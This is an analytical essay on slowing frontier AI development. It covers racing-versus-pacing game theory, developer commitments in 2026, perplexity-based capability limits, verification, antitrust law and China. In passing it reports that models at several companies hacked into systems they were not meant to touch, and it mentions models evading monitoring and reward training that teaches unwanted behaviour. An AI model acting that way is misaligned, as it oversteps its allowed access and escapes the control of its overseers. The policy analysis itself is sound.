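| 5% to 15% | *λ* between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Below 5%, either firm can do better by racing than by pacing, whatever its rival does.

Between 5% and 15%, each firm's best choice depends on the other's, as in the spoiled-prize table. Both firms can keep to a slower pace if each will race permanently once the other speeds up. But if each expects the other to race anyway, a firm that slows down alone loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety.

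Above 15%, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival were certain to race. At half speed, it gives up profit growth of 15% a year, but until its rival catches up, it avoids a danger that would outweigh that loss.

Promises and meetings are therefore most useful in the middle range, where firms will slow down if they expect each other to. If the hazard is below 5%, or the firms think it is, talking won't help, and something else has to change what they gain by racing. Faster safety research would help in every case, because firms would give up less growth by waiting for it. If *g* were 0.8, the two limits would fall to 2% and 6%.

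Firms' willingness to pause also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety. Suppose the hazard rate is 10% and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. If the firms are level with each other, a pause is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. With *g* at 0.5, that means AI can be no more than 1.6 years ahead. If the gap is larger, both firms prefer to keep racing despite the risk. Selfish firms may therefore be least willing to pause when safety is furthest behind.

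### Models that rivals can't see

In the model so far, each firm always knows how capable its rival's AI is, but real developers keep new models to themselves for weeks or months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if both race afterwards.

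Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last, here with the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 15%.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

In this example, a few months of secrecy hardly matter unless the hazard is close to 5%. But secrecy is a much bigger obstacle in an industry that grows as fast as AI does. If every rate in the example were 11 times as high, so that racing tripled profits each year, every lag would be one-eleventh as long. The 5.8 years would shrink to about six months, and the one year to about a month. OpenAI's best unreleased model is roughly ten weeks ahead of its products, a lag that might then be too long.

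Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, perhaps by letting an outside evaluator track it.

### What developers promised in 2026

Between July and December 2026, companies, employees and governments proposed or adopted measures that they linked to pacing or safety, but few of these measures limit the speed of AI development.

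| Measure | Does it limit speed? | Whom does it bind? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' open letter (July) | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators (12 September) | No | Anthropic | METR, with others to follow |
| White House Accord (29 September) | No | Five developers and Nvidia, but not legally | Company staff, outside auditors and board committees |
| Paris Call (9 November) | No | Ten companies and six countries that signed | Outside testers "where appropriate" |
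| OpenAI's proposed capability limits (22 November) | Yes, if developers adopt them | Each developer that adopts them | Not settled |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day rule (30 November) | Yes, a little | Anthropic | In principle, its embedded evaluators |

The employees' letter asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

Amodei proposed three steps in September. Anthropic would take the first on its own, giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Only the last two steps could slow the whole field, and Anthropic can't take either by itself. Parekh recalls that Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the plan within hours,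 while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and Washington called it a hoax.

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls for four layers: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems they weren't meant to touch, as models at several of the companies had done. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

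*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Both descriptions are fair. There is no limit on the pace of development yet, but the outside auditors could one day check compliance with one. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Altman has since suggested using those meetings to discuss capability limits.

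Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Even a strict speed limit in the Call would therefore have left out much of frontier AI development.

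In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, audits and shared alerts could help rivals learn about each other sooner. That makes an existing agreement to go slowly more stable, but it gives no developer a reason to slow down first.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

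The AI Futures Project has modelled these delays. Lifland reports that, in the median result, the six-week training delay alone postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The 14-day rule would do more if Anthropic kept it throughout a rapid take-off, because it would apply again to each new model.

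| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The figures for 60–90 days are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these medians come from very wide ranges.

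In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates a longer delay from the 14-day rule but still finds it hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations separate today's Claude from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, waiting 14 days for each generation adds 84 days in total. He assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during the waits.

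In practice, developers would keep using the older model for research during the wait. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, then 14 days with the old model achieve as much as 9.3 days with the new one. The wait therefore delays progress by 4.7 days per generation, or four weeks over six generations. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be seven days per generation. The advantage of a waiting period over a fixed delay is that it slows progress most when AI is helping most.

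Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and therefore have to wait. Parekh says Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. The measures also include moving more than 100 people from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved. This could matter more than the training delay because it takes experienced people out of capabilities research, but the AI Futures Project's figures don't cover it.

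Amodei says that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For Anthropic it could be, since a six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. But if the AI Futures Project is right, the delay gives the world only a few extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive. A training delay by one company is therefore a very poor way to slow the field, given how much of its lead the company could lose. Anthropic did use the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, a benefit that doesn't depend on whether rivals slow down.

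### Limiting perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would limit what models can do instead of making companies wait. Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers set "common limits" using log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, on average, after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In his account, each developer could promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring how its AI behaves.

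A major advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that the limit accounts for methods that give a better pretrained model for the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by a METR employee who makes this point. The advantage matters because much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic seems to come from better methods.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to relying on perplexity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, explains that perplexity measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model later learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log-perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A lower log-perplexity should indicate a stronger model. GPT-4.5's is lower than o3's, so a perplexity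 limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scores 137 on the index and o3 scores 149.

A limit on log-perplexity could have missed most of OpenAI's recent progress, because the log-perplexity of its models barely changed for years after GPT-4. A 2023 agreement to go no further than GPT-4's figure would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly all of OpenAI's other models until 2026, including the first ones that reason at length.

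A study of open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity could slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 reasoning models' base models and compared it with their scores on Epoch's index. Models with the same perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a strict limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

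Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models. The result also comes from years when nobody had a limit to work around. Kaplan's second objection is that companies would respond to a limit with more reward training, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to do things people don't want. Anthropic trains its models with rewards in thousands of environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the time under a limit looking for better training methods and then make a larger jump when the limit rose.

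The measure is also easy to cheat. A developer could change its training to worsen the score without making the model less useful. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, because it gives such text zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. Developers have no reason to do this today, but they would have one under a limit.

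Kaplan would keep perplexity but add measures of the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would close the largest gap but bring back the problem perplexity was meant to avoid. Companies can tune models to known tests, and the tests become less informative as scores approach 100%. A combination seems better than either alone, because a company would have to cheat in several ways at once.

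### What an outsider would have to see

If Anthropic promised to stop at a certain perplexity, OpenAI would want to know that it had stopped. Each company now calculates perplexity on its own private code, and companies also split text into tokens differently, so their figures can't be compared. Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable at first, because the change from one of a company's models to the next is still informative. It is less acceptable for a shared limit, since each company would be checking its own compliance with a test it had written. An outside evaluator could fix this by running every company's models on the same secret text and adjusting for how each company splits text into tokens.

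To check that a company is observing a waiting period, the evaluator would have to see when a model finished training and which models the company's research agents were using, both of which leave records. A cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, requires records of what every large group of chips is doing. Someone would also have to judge what counts as capabilities research, because a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful.

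Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The research and compute measures are close to what a pacing agreement would need. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them the kind of access its internal risk teams have.

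The company's record so far is mixed, given its redactions and the cancelled compute check during METR's study. Its worry about helping competitors is reasonable, and every developer in a pacing agreement would share it. But rivals only need someone they trust to see the evidence and tell them promptly whether the company is keeping its promise. For a perplexity limit or a waiting period, the answer could be yes or no, which would reveal very little about how the models work.

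### What the law allows

American developers that agreed on a pace would risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. In 1969, the US government sued the big carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

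A concern for safety may not be a good defence in an antitrust case. A society of engineers banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify such an agreement by saying that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

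Companies have more freedom to set common safety standards, and each can decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes others will follow. This may be one reason why Pachocki's limits are ones each developer would adopt individually. But a company can also drop a promise it made on its own, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law therefore leaves companies most free to agree on audits, reports and shared tests, which slow development the least.

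A law that set the pace would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also bind companies that don't want to slow down. Two of the five principles Amodei proposes for legislation would limit pace directly. One is the 60- to 90-day waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen. The other would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and he prefers a cap on research compute to the capability limits. Some critics object that such laws would mainly protect the companies already in front.

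Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two proposals in Congress that could affect the pace of AI development. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the AI Futures Project's entire full-speed scenario. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That could delay products without slowing research inside companies, and might lengthen the time during which rivals can't see each other's best models.

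### Pacing with China outside

An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese ones. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If American developers went at half speed and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would disappear in a year and a twelve-month lead in two years. Chinese progress might slow too, since some of it comes from studying and copying American models, but nobody knows by how much.

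Amodei would use export controls to extend the American lead, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills in Congress for this purpose. If the controls work, American companies can go slowly for longer. But the controls also make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. In their pacing equilibrium, whoever is behind keeps racing until it catches up while the leader waits, and then both go slowly. Amodei, however, wants China to accept a slower pace while it is still behind and the United States is trying to keep it there. The Chinese government could easily see this as an offer to make its disadvantage permanent.

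The American government is just as unlikely to wait for China to catch up. A deal might still be possible if both governments thought the danger was great enough, because in the model a high enough hazard makes even a leader with a determined rival slow down. Lifland thinks an American pause would help persuade China that the United States was serious.

Such an agreement would need inspectors in both countries, or some way to track chips and large training runs from outside. Anthropic could invite METR in without permission, but a Chinese company would be unlikely to admit foreign evaluators without its government's approval, and the American government might be just as reluctant to allow Chinese inspectors into OpenAI. The two governments are working towards a hotline that they could use to warn each other about accidents, but it would not show either side how fast the other was developing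 AI.
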